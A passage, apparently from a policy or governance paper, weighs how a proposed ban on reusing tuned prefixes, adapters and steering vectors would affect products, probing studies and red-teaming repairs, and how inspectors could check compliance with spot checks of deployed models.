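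Taken literally, a ban on reuse in training would miss everything in this section, because a prefix, cache or adapter works as soon as the developer attaches it to the model, with no further training. *Tina* (2025) describes adapters that let a developer switch a model's reasoning on and off without storing a second copy of the model. The ban would therefore have to cover use in a product or any other work outside the declared study. It should also apply when a developer moves the numbers from one model to another. In the follow-up on steering vectors, vectors from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the chat version 74 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors.

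Such a ban would barely affect probing studies and attribution, because researchers use the tuned numbers only to learn about the model. Like other limits on reuse, it would hinder repairs after red-teaming, including gradient-tuned defences such as RPO, so those uses would need their own permission.

Inspectors could verify compliance with part of this ban using the spot checks from the inference-only schemes, which should expose an undeclared prefix or adapter that changes a model's answers. These checks would cover the model in use, where any gain in capability would matter, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge every gradient job on the day it ran.
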